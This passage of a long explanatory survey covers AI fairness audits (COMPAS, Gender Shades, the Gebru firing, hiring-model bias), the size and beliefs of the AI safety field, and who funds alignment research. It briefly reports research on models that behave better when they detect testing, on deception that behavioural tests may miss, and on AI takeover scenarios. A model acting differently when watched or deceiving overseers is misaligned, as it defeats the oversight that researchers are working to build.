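The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which means the program predicts everyone's behaviour perfectly. Without perfect prediction, all three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that even meeting all three approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The result also applies to human judges, so a court cannot avoid it by not using the program.

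These theorems don't determine which standard a court should choose. That depends partly on what happens to people with a high score. A mistaken rating may do little harm if it leads to help with finding work, but if it leads to jail, an innocent person can lose months of freedom. Chouldechova worked out the effect of a simple policy that gives higher-risk defendants longer sentences. If the difference were ten months, ProPublica's error rates imply that, among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve about two months more on average than white defendants.

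The theorems also take the base rates as given. COMPAS's users want to know about crime, but the data record arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects policing, and a program can still be perfectly calibrated to the arrest data. Choosing between the two standards does not correct this. Many in the ethics community therefore moved from asking which formula is fair to whether courts should use such scores at all, especially since COMPAS was not very accurate. When ProPublica compared a defendant who reoffended with one who did not, COMPAS put the reoffender in the higher risk category only about 64% of the time.

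### A test that companies noticed

Outsiders could study COMPAS because Florida has strong public records laws. Most commercial AI can't be studied this way, so researchers test the product itself. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold these programs to software developers, but none had published its program's accuracy on a standard test.

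The existing collections of test photographs were part of the problem. In the two that Buolamwini and Gebru examined, 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so a program could do badly on darker faces and still get an excellent score. They assembled a better-balanced collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin type. These were the error rates:

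| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's program was about 94% accurate overall, but a darker-skinned woman could have learned very little from that figure about how well it would work for her. The gap in accuracy also appeared among South African members of parliament alone, whose portraits were consistently good, so poorer photographs from the African parliaments did not explain it.

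Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the companies two months before the press reported them. All three soon released new versions. By August 2018 the gap in error rates between the best- and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from about 34 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon's program, which the original study had not covered, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women that month. This suggests that publicly naming companies gets them to improve their programs, although nobody knows how Amazon's program had performed a year earlier. Companies could also have tuned their programs to this kind of portrait without improving them much on other images.

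IBM reported that its own test of the new version found an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but the outside test found 17%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%. Without an independent test, customers would have seen only the 3.5% figure.

The improvement also had drawbacks. To get more varied training data, IBM collected faces from Flickr photographs whose owners had not agreed to this use. A program that recognises darker faces better is also better at helping police track people with darker skin. After protests against racism and police violence in June 2020, IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until a federal law governed the technology. The protests probably influenced these decisions more than any research paper did, but campaigners had been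 using *Gender Shades* to argue for such limits.

### "Stochastic parrots" and Google

By 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell were co-leading Google's Ethical AI team. In the paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, they and the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major asked whether language models could be too big.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that training large models uses a great deal of energy, and that the people most exposed to climate change may get nothing in return. One example was the Maldives, whose language the large models of the time did not serve. The paper also argued that the training data are too large for anyone to examine, and that size does not make them representative. OpenAI had collected GPT-2's training data by following links on Reddit, where about two thirds of American users were men and a similar share were under 30. Filters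 can make the data even less representative. One widely used dataset left out any web page with a word from a list of obscenities, which also removed pages where gay people wrote about their own lives.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" takes its title from its last argument, that a language model combines words according to how often they occur together, without any reference to meaning. Readers supply the meaning themselves, and so may trust text that nobody is accountable for. The paper recommends that developers weigh the environmental impact and financial cost before they start, choose their data deliberately, and collect no more than they can document.

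The claim about meaning has proved the least reliable guide to what models can do. Models built on the same principle have since produced original mathematics, including the disproof of Erdős's conjecture in 2026, and it makes little practical difference whether we call this understanding. The arguments about energy, data and misplaced trust don't depend on the claim about meaning. For example, a very capable model can still mainly reflect the views of the people who wrote most of its training text.

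Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She replied that she would do so only on certain conditions, including knowing who had criticised the paper, and would otherwise arrange a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group to complain about how Google treated women and minority staff. On 2 December 2020 Google ended her employment immediately, which she describes as being fired.

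Google said that Gebru had resigned, and that it had declined her conditions and accepted her decision to leave. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, wrote that the paper was submitted for internal review only a day before it was due, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues replied that Google often approved papers at such short notice. Thousands of Google employees and outside researchers signed a protest letter. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that her departure had led some staff to question their place at the company, but did not say that the company had been wrong. In February 2021 Google also fired Mitchell, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. The paper appeared at FAccT a month later.

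Whether Gebru resigned or was fired, Google had tried to stop its own ethics researchers from publishing criticism of a technology central to its business. A reviewer's complaint about missing citations would normally lead to a revision, not a withdrawal. A year after she left, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) so that she and others could do this kind of research without depending on a large technology company.

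### Auditing language models

Auditors now spend much of their time on language models, which employers use to sort job applications. The basic method is to change one detail, such as the applicant's name, and see whether the model's answer changes. In 2025 Jiafu An and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 made-up CVs. When qualifications were the same, the models tended to give women higher scores and Black men lower ones. A 2024 University of Washington study tested other models in a different way and found that they usually preferred men's names. Such results apply to a particular model and task, so an auditor cannot test a model once and certify it for every use.

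Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues then tested whether human reviewers would correct the bias. In their 2025 experiment, 528 people chose between applicants with the help of recommendations that the researchers had biased by race. Participants chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. Companies and regulators often rely on human review as a safeguard, but this result suggests it may achieve little when the reviewer sees the recommendation first.

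In a 2024 audit, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models text in African American English and in standard English, without mentioning race. In hypothetical murder trials, the models sentenced the speaker to death in about 28% of cases when the text was in African American English and 23% when it was in standard English. Alignment training on human feedback had taught models to speak well of Black people when asked about them directly, but had not removed this prejudice, so an audit that relied on direct questions would have missed it.

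Legislators have begun to require audits. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish the results of a yearly independent test for bias by race and sex. But in December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement was weak. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies.

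### Documents, workers and power

An audit shows what a system does but seldom why. In 2018 Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, as electronic components do, stating who collected it, how, and for what use. Mitchell, Gebru and others added "model cards", which report a model's performance for different groups and warn against unsuitable uses. Many developers now publish what they call model cards, but often leave out the details about training data that the inventors wanted. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores major developers out of 100 on what they disclose. Their average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in December 2025, partly because the criteria had become stricter.

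Documentation can also show whose labour went into a system. RLHF needs people to compare answers, and safety filters need people to label examples of abuse. In January 2023 *TIME* reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour reading descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train such a filter. DAIR and two German institutions support a project in which data workers investigate their own workplaces. These researchers judge whether a model is ethical partly by how the people who did this work were treated.

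AI Now concentrates on power. In its 2025 report *Artificial Power*, it argued that a few companies' control of AI lets them shape jobs and public services without the consent of the people affected. It called for firm legal limits and a larger role for organised workers. Shifting power in this way is the most political of the community's aims, and the hardest to test. Researchers can measure whether an error rate has fallen, but they have no comparable measure of who gets to decide. However, making COMPAS more accurate would not shift power, because whoever bought it would still choose between its two kinds of error.

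### Why some members reject the word

Some fairness researchers are content to say that they work on alignment, which fits the view Christian gave Wiblin and Harris that fairness and alignment are one project. A program trained mostly on lighter faces that fails on darker ones has the same problem as the cleaning robot that applies in a factory what it learned in an office. Developers increasingly use "alignment" to cover fairness, and Anthropic counted social bias among the alignment faults it assigned to its automated researchers.

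Others object to the term "misalignment", for several reasons listed in *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024). The term can be a euphemism when someone is denied a job or a loan because of a biased program. The plain word for that is discrimination, which also has legal consequences. "Misalignment" suggests that an engineer can bring two well-defined things into line, when people's interests conflict and somebody has to lose. Some members also associate the term with a community whose priorities they dispute. They have similar complaints about "near-term", which can make discrimination sound like a passing problem, and about reserving "safety" for human extinction, since a wrongful arrest is also a matter of safety for the person arrested.

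Bristow and colleagues add that the two communities overlap and disagree internally, so a reader can't infer a researcher's views from the word she uses. The word "alignment" also fits some of the fairness community's work better than the rest. Microsoft presumably wanted its program to recognise darker-skinned women, so its failure to do so was a clear failure of alignment. With COMPAS, the court first had to choose between two reasonable aims, which is the difficulty that Gabriel and the social choice theorists describe. But a face recognition system that finds every protester in a crowd may do exactly what the police want, and making it work better would not satisfy researchers who want to ban it.

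## How many people work on alignment, and what do they believe?

The most detailed headcount covers the safety community and leaves out most of the ethics community. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on policy, governance and advocacy, up from an estimated 300 and 100 in 2022. Two half-time researchers count as one full-time equivalent.

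McAleese listed every safety organisation he could find and estimated the size of each from its team page, LinkedIn and its publications. He called each final figure "an intuitive guess". His technical list has 67 active organisations with 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs), and the largest are the UK AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40) and METR (31). His non-technical list has 49 organisations with 500 FTEs, including 50 at the European AI Office and 40 at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

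The field has grown since 2022, but part of the increase comes from better counting. In 2022 McAleese thought that fewer than 50 people had worked on technical safety in 2016. He now puts that year's figure above 100, partly because he has found more organisations and partly because he now assumes that each organisation has always been its present size, which gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. McAleese agreed with a reader who had been in the field in 2015 that the estimate for that year was too high. The assumption doesn't affect the total for 2025, but it inflates the totals for early years, so his growth rate of 21% a year for technical FTEs is probably too low.

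### How far off is the count?

Readers corrected several entries in the list. One believed that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30, and a member of CHAI put its technical staff at 18, not 10. Some entries are too high. The list gives 25 FTEs to Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very advanced AI. The method also misses people who spend only part of their time on safety, or who work on it in a laboratory that doesn't call it safety.

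The AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute in London appear with 15 FTEs each, but DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League do not appear. Counting fairness researchers as alignment researchers, as Brian Christian does, would give a much larger total, but nobody seems to have produced one.

Company teams are the hardest to count. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI how many people they had working on safety. They gave no figures, so she turned to Glass.ai, a London firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the firm found 373 people working on safety, out of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of them, about three times McAleese's figure for its technical staff.

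The two counts measure different things. Glass.ai included people who keep AI tools secure or protect users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts, and outsiders paid to find faults. Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low. Anthropic said safety was part of the work of all its key teams, but declined to give its own number.

McAleese's technical list has 85 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Replacing them with Glass.ai's 373 would raise his technical total from 604 to about 890. That is a plausible size for the technical safety community in early 2026, but it combines a narrow definition with a wide one. It may also have become outdated quickly, because the staff transfers Anthropic announced in November 2026 could double its share of the count. No one appears to have published a new count of the whole field for 2026.

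### Where they are

If each organisation on McAleese's technical list is counted at its headquarters, more than 40% of the FTEs are in the San Francisco Bay Area and about a fifth are in London. Berkeley alone has CHAI, METR, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center. London has the AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research. These shares are approximate because the larger companies have safety staff in both places.

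University groups account for about 130 of the 604. These groups are more widely scattered, from MIT and the University of Wisconsin to Peking University, and the list is likely to miss many academics because it is based on organisations.

The two lists include about 45 FTEs in China, 4% of the total. Ten of them are in Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, and most of the rest work on governance in Beijing. One reader pointed out that even some Chinese institutes with "AI safety" in their names were missing. The lists seem to contain no organisation based elsewhere in Asia, although Japan, Singapore and South Korea have set up government AI safety institutes.

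### How they enter

The slowest way into technical research is a doctorate in a group such as CHAI or Dylan Hadfield-Menell's at MIT, and many people now start with something shorter. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit, runs introductory courses online. MATS, which began in 2021, pairs junior researchers with experienced ones for about three months. Apollo Research grew out of the programme. MATS reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and that 10% founded an organisation, but it selects people who were already likely to succeed.

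Many similar fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but by one rough estimate they will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. If 80% of 2,000 people found work in the field, they would add 1,600 people to a field that McAleese estimated at 1,100 the year before. Some people complete several fellowships, and the field may be larger than he estimated, but it is unlikely that most programmes place as large a share of their graduates as MATS does.

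The field is short of experienced people. New researchers need supervision, and few people can provide it, so employers look for applicants who can already work alone. Organisations also struggle to hire senior managers and operations staff, because nearly all of the field's fellowships select for research ability.

### Counting papers

The number of published papers is a second measure of the field's size. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, trained a machine-learning model to find English-language papers about AI safety. The subject has no standard definition, so ETO wrote its own, a very broad one that also covers security and related concerns. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such papers from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research.

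ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* extended the data to 2024. The new figures for the two leading countries cover 2019 to 2024, and a paper belongs to a country if at least one author works there:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 11,829 | 6,772 |
| All AI papers | 261,681 | 459,932 |
| Safety papers as a share of AI papers | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Growth in safety papers | 66% | 365% |
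| Growth in all AI papers | 35% | 119% |

American papers made up 21% of the world's safety papers and 14% of its AI papers, according to ETO. That implies about 56,000 safety papers worldwide out of 1.9 million AI papers, or 3%. The rise from 2% may not be real, because ETO also improved its author data and subject classification. By the old figures, Americans wrote about 13,500 safety papers from 2018 to 2023. The new figures give fewer, even though they replace 2018 with 2024, when output was much higher, so only a change in method can explain the drop.

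The comparison between the two countries is more reliable, since both columns come from the same edition. China produces far more AI research than the United States, but the share it devotes to safety is only a third as large. China is catching up, and it already produces 12% of the world's safety papers, which suggests that a headcount placing only 4% of the people there misses many researchers. ETO leaves out papers published only in Chinese, so it probably undercounts China's safety research too.

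ETO's 56,000 papers average more than 9,000 a year, or about 15 for each of McAleese's 604 technical researchers. Most of the authors must therefore be people he didn't count, such as academics who work on security or reliability and may not think of themselves as part of the safety community.

The share of papers about safety at the leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, based on a language model's sorting of every accepted paper by title and abstract. Some of that increase could come from researchers using the word "safety" for work they would once have described differently, but a rise of about 25 times is too large for relabelling alone to explain.

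McKinlay and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for computer-science papers specifically on value alignment, published up to November 2023. They kept 128 of the 734 papers they found and added 44 more from the bibliographies. Papers began to appear in significant numbers around 2015, the year of the Puerto Rico conference.

About a quarter of these 172 papers cite Nick Bostrom, most often for his concern about superintelligence. That makes him unusually influential, though a citation doesn't show agreement. McKinlay and colleagues concluded that superintelligence had strongly motivated the field but didn't represent the whole problem. Their sample leaves out the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where the safety community publishes much of its work and where Bostrom's ideas have had more influence.

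### What 17 researchers told an interviewer

McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts for the research organisation FAR AI between March 2023 and February 2024, and reported their views in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024). He chose them for their seniority, their range of opinions and backgrounds, and how easily he could reach them. All of them accepted to some degree that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Nobody from MIRI was available, although several interviewees criticised it. McLean did not raise every subject with everyone, so his counts of how many people held a view are minimums.

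Seven gave some credence to the standard story, in which an AI with the wrong goals takes control of the world, and two rejected it. One of the two, Alex Turner, said that language models had turned out to understand what people mean by a request well. He thought an AI might still take over because someone had told it to. The law professor Gillian Hadfield feared instead that people would stop trusting banks and courts that relied on AI systems unable to follow social rules. She compared this to a bank run, in which fear of a collapse is enough to cause one.

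Many of them had little confidence in any figure for the probability of catastrophe, and many thought the question unhelpful. Nora Belrose, however, put the probability of an AI takeover at around 1% and that of permanent extreme inequality at around 5%. McLean also cites a much larger survey, in which 2,704 machine-learning researchers gave a median probability of 5% that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction. Most of these researchers do not work on safety, so the survey shows that the worry has spread beyond the safety community but doesn't measure how worried that community is.

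Interpretability was the most common choice when people were asked which research would reduce the risk most. Six people chose it, but two had doubts about it. Four chose testing how models behave and four chose research on governance. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thought that people could not rule out deception without looking inside a model. He argued that developers can change how they train a model, but can't tell whether a change has made deception more or less likely. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, thought there might not be time to make interpretability work. She thought behavioural tests could provide 85% of what was needed, while interpretability might provide all of it, but only after breakthroughs that nobody had made yet.

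Later results have weakened both positions. DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritised a leading technique, and Apollo Research found that models behave better when they detect that they are being tested.

When McLean asked what mistakes their own field had made, nine of the interviewees said it had relied too much on long, abstract arguments, especially those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Some made the same criticism of MIRI's mathematics. Hubinger defended that work, saying that researchers had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on when MIRI did most of it, though he now thought the best research was experimental.

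Eight people called the field too insular, complaining that it dismissed AI ethics, ignored the social sciences, or published on its own forums instead of submitting work for peer review. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR AI, said that stopping a language model from saying toxic things is a good test of whether anyone can align it, so the ethics and safety communities often want the same result. He also said that the safety community "quite possibly has been harmful for the world".

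Five people thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed. Each was founded partly out of concern about safety, and they now compete to build the technology their founders feared. Daniel Filan compared this to people worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies.

Three interviewees opposed campaigning for a pause in AI development, and one supported it. One argument against was that a pause would leave alignment researchers with only weak models to study. Dario Amodei had held a similar view in 2023. The interviews are too old and too few to show that the field still opposes a pause, and the company employees' open letter of July 2026 doesn't show that it now favours one, because the letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

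## Who pays for alignment research, and does the money shape it?

AI companies pay for their own alignment teams and seldom publish the cost. Outside the companies, most of the known funding comes from one couple, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the former journalist Cari Tuna. They give mainly through Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, they have given away more than $4 billion, and the largest share has gone to global health.

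### Early grants and a collapse

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, when it contributed to the Future of Life Institute's research programme alongside Elon Musk. In August 2016 it gave Berkeley about $5.6 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit.

It also gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite strong doubts about the institute's mathematical research. A year later it committed $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outside machine-learning expert thought highly of MIRI's paper on logical induction.

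In 2022 the field briefly seemed to have a second donor of this size. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund that February and hoped to give between $100 million and $1 billion within a year, with AI among its main subjects. By the end of June the fund had committed about $132 million. FTX collapsed in November, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that it probably could not honour many of its promises. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Some groups lost money they had planned to spend, and others worried that FTX's creditors would demand the return of grants already paid.

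### How much comes from one source

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders and estimates what each gives to AI safety. These are the best known, with the totals for the whole list:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
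| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| All 13 funders | $566 million | about $1.85 billion |

Coefficient gave about 72% of the 2025 total. The list counts money twice when a large funder gives it to a smaller one that then passes it on. If everything that two small funds, Manifund and AISTOF, gave in 2025 had come from other funders on the list, Coefficient's share would be 75%. But $85 million of Coefficient's total comes from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, and leaving that out lowers the share to 67%.

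The list also leaves out the Future of Life Institute's $7 million and the British government's main alignment fund, but adding both would still leave Coefficient with about two thirds. It also omits the much larger sums that companies spend on their own teams and universities spend on their own staff, so the 72% is a share of outside philanthropy and a poor guide to the total cost of alignment research.

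Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives lower figures, $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, for technical safety, security and training people for the field. Coefficient expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Manifund describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks, which would include biosecurity. But Coefficient counts its biosecurity grants separately, at more than $150 million so far that year.

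If Manifund's forecasts are right, Coefficient's share will fall to about 54% in 2026. That figure understates the field's dependence on Moskovitz, because he also gives through other funds on the list.

### What the other funders want

Jaan Tallinn, who helped pay for the Puerto Rico conference, is the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He is unusually willing to support restrictions on AI. His priorities include speed limits on development, liability laws and off-switches, as well as AI that helps people think or improves healthcare.

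Longview Philanthropy mostly advises rich donors on which grants to make. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, pays for academic research. In 2025 it gave $10 million to 27 safety projects, though its wider AI programme focuses more on beneficial uses and on making AI more capable.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could soon be the second-largest funder. Its "AI resilience" programme covers defence against biological and cyber attacks, model safety, and AI's effects on young people. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants under it. By 1 November it had not published a list of recipients, according to Manifund, and researchers had no way to apply.

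### How a grant is chosen

Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research. A member of staff investigates a group and recommends a sum, and a typical grant then needs active approval from only one other person. Coefficient says it removed other steps to save time, because it thinks AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years. Twelve days after first speaking with the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for an institute, with him as founder, to interest mathematicians in AI safety.

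Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Geoffrey Irving's new organisation, Resolution. The grant was confirmed six weeks after their first conversation. Resolution will get $108 million unconditionally and the other $52 million only if it hires well and needs the computing power. It has no other funder yet, though it hopes to find some once it has shown that AI can speed up its research. Resolution will give part of the money to other researchers, so Coefficient's choice of one group will also influence who else gets funded.

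The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks several part-time recommenders to judge applications, and uses software to combine their judgements. The recommenders estimate how much good each additional sum of money would do at each applicant. Suppose a recommender has $300,000 to assign. She thinks group A would do 10 units of good with its first $100,000 and 4 with its second, while group B would do 7 with its first and 6 with its second. The software assigns each $100,000 where it would do the most good by her estimates, so A gets $100,000 and B gets $200,000. Because each recommender has her own budget, an applicant can get funding if just one of them strongly favours it.

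Twelve recommenders, two of them anonymous, took part in the fund's main round of 2026. They recommended $63.1 million for 114 organisations, more than twice what the fund had expected. The fund had been the best-known alternative to Moskovitz's own grantmaker, but he has now joined it as a second donor and will pay $29 million of the total, nearly half.

The fund had expected to distribute $2–4 million through the round's section on freedom, but the recommendations came to $31.2 million. The chief executive of the company that runs the process admitted that it had caused confusion and delays, and that some recommended applications had not gone forward. The company had asked a panel of outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants, and had to clarify that the panel could not veto them. One panel member, FAR AI, lists the fund among its main supporters.

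Recommenders also have little time. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, thezvi (2025) wrote that he had worked well beyond the required hours in the 2024 and 2025 rounds and still had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. Coefficient's full-time staff can investigate more carefully, but if they misjudge a subject, far fewer other donors can make up for it.

### A government fund, with company money

The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025, works more like a traditional science funder. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. It funded 60 projects, fewer than 8% of the applications.

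The fund has £27 million, less than a quarter of what Coefficient gave Resolution, but it reaches people who had not worked on alignment before. Economists at Yale and MIT will study, among other things, how letting an AI remember or forget could change its behaviour. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects, which get $165,000 each for a year. One will use statistics to estimate failure rates too low for ordinary testing to detect, a problem the Alignment Research Center also works on.

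Governments and charities share the cost with companies whose models the research is about, including Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money pays for projects reviewers have already approved and does not influence the selection. This protects individual decisions fairly well, but a future round could still suffer if the institute's staff began to worry about losing a large contributor.

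Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, has promised computing power instead of cash. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* values the pledge at $50 million a year for five years. University groups in Oxford and London will use the computing power to study the safety of AI agents and robots. Academics often lack the computers they need, so this could help them a great deal. But it can't pay salaries, and the pledge may cost Nvidia less than its stated value.

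### Money for work on present harms

The foundations that support the ethics community are mostly older and have broader aims. In 2017 the Knight Foundation, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy and others set up a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI. Timnit Gebru started the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021 with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center. In 2023 ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest.

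Their largest commitment is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations, including MacArthur, Omidyar Network, Ford and Mozilla. In October 2025 it announced that it would spend $500 million over five years. It focuses on democracy, education, work, culture and security. The members want the public to have more say in how AI develops, which is close to the AI Now Institute's aim of shifting power away from a few companies.

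Humanity AI's funding averages $100 million a year, about a quarter of Coefficient's AI grants in 2025 and a tenth of what Coefficient planned for 2026. The gap in research funding could be wider still, since Humanity AI also supports schools, artists and workers. However, ethics researchers often have university posts or public grants, which neither funder's total includes.

Some of this money also comes from the industry being studied. Mozilla gets most of its income from Google, and in 2019 Amazon and the US National Science Foundation each put $10 million into a programme on fairness in AI. The fairness conference FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship in 2021 after Google fired Margaret Mitchell.

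### Do donors decide what researchers study?

The most detailed critique is a 2024 ethnographic study, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, the far future and threats to human survival have merged into one community, and that its ways of recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They examined the community's online forums and career advice, its forecasting, its research and its prize competitions.

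A student might, for example, learn about extinction risk on a forum, take career advice from people who already worry about it, win a fellowship and write a forecast. A funder could then cite that forecast as a reason to pay for more fellowships. Everyone involved could be sincere, yet an outsider with a good objection might never take part. Several researchers in the field made a similar complaint when McLean interviewed them.

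Money can strengthen this loop when the same donor supports several parts of it. Coefficient has paid for career advice, fellowships, forecasting and research, as well as some of the journalism about the field. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, which describes the donors' personal ties, discloses that Coefficient is the publication's main funder.

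Ahmed and colleagues show how beliefs circulate, but a belief that spreads through a closed group can still be true. Their account also fits the field less well than it once did, because the leading machine-learning conferences now publish many safety papers and the Alignment Project's applicants came from hundreds of institutions, many of them outside this community.

There is more direct evidence that donors influence which work gets done. In 2024 Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, stopped funding several small subjects that Open Philanthropy had supported, including the possible welfare of digital minds, and those who worked on them had to look for other donors. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, which invites people to found AI safety organisations and lists initiatives that Coefficient wants to exist, described as "critical, unsolved problems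 that no one owns" (*Project Tailwind*, 2026). The programme automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, so someone who wanted to audit hiring software would need another funder.

Donors can also discourage certain kinds of speech. The company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process doesn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. In October 2026 the fund withdrew one recommendation because it objected to the recipient's public statements. A donor may reasonably refuse to support people who call for violence, as the company does. But "coarsen" is much vaguer, so a researcher who depends on the fund may criticise AI companies more gently than she would like.

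But donors did not invent most of the research programmes. MIRI was already working on its mathematics before Open Philanthropy gave it anything, and learning from human feedback came out of OpenAI and DeepMind. Irving's plan for Resolution grew out of years of research on debate. In these cases, money expanded research on existing ideas, and the donors may simply have agreed with the people they paid. There is no good evidence that Coefficient or another large donor has made researchers change their results. Coefficient's power lies mainly in deciding which groups can hire, and that power is considerable because it provides about 70% of the philanthropic money.

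An obvious way to limit a funder's influence is to have several funders. FAR AI raised over $30 million in 2025 from five main supporters, including Coefficient and a fund set up by AI companies, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) says that diverse funding helps it stay independent. It doesn't say how much each supporter gave, and having five gives little protection if most of the money comes from one.

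### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Several of the field's main donors have invested in Anthropic, one of the companies the field studies. Tallinn led its $124 million funding round in 2021, and the other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a charity now called Macroscopic. The funders on Manifund's list connected to these four investors (Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences and Macroscopic) together gave about 85% of the 2025 total.

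For instance, a donor with such a stake could support rules that Anthropic can meet more easily than its rivals, or avoid funding groups that want to stop all the companies. Tallinn's record is evidence against the worry about avoiding such groups, since he funds work on speed limits and off-switches that could lower the value of his own shares.

In early 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake, worth about $500 million that November, into a non-profit vehicle. They have promised that any large profit will go to philanthropy, and Tuna told Forbes India that they wanted to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They no longer stand to get richer from the stake, but they will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

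Coefficient went further in October 2026. When it invests in companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity, it will now by default donate any shares it receives to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that this is meant to keep Coefficient's work on AI policy independent. Some financial incentive remains, because Coefficient has supported the charity for 15 years and could give it less if the shares did well, but this is much weaker than the incentive from owning the shares. The policy applies only to future investments, so it doesn't cover the older Anthropic stake.

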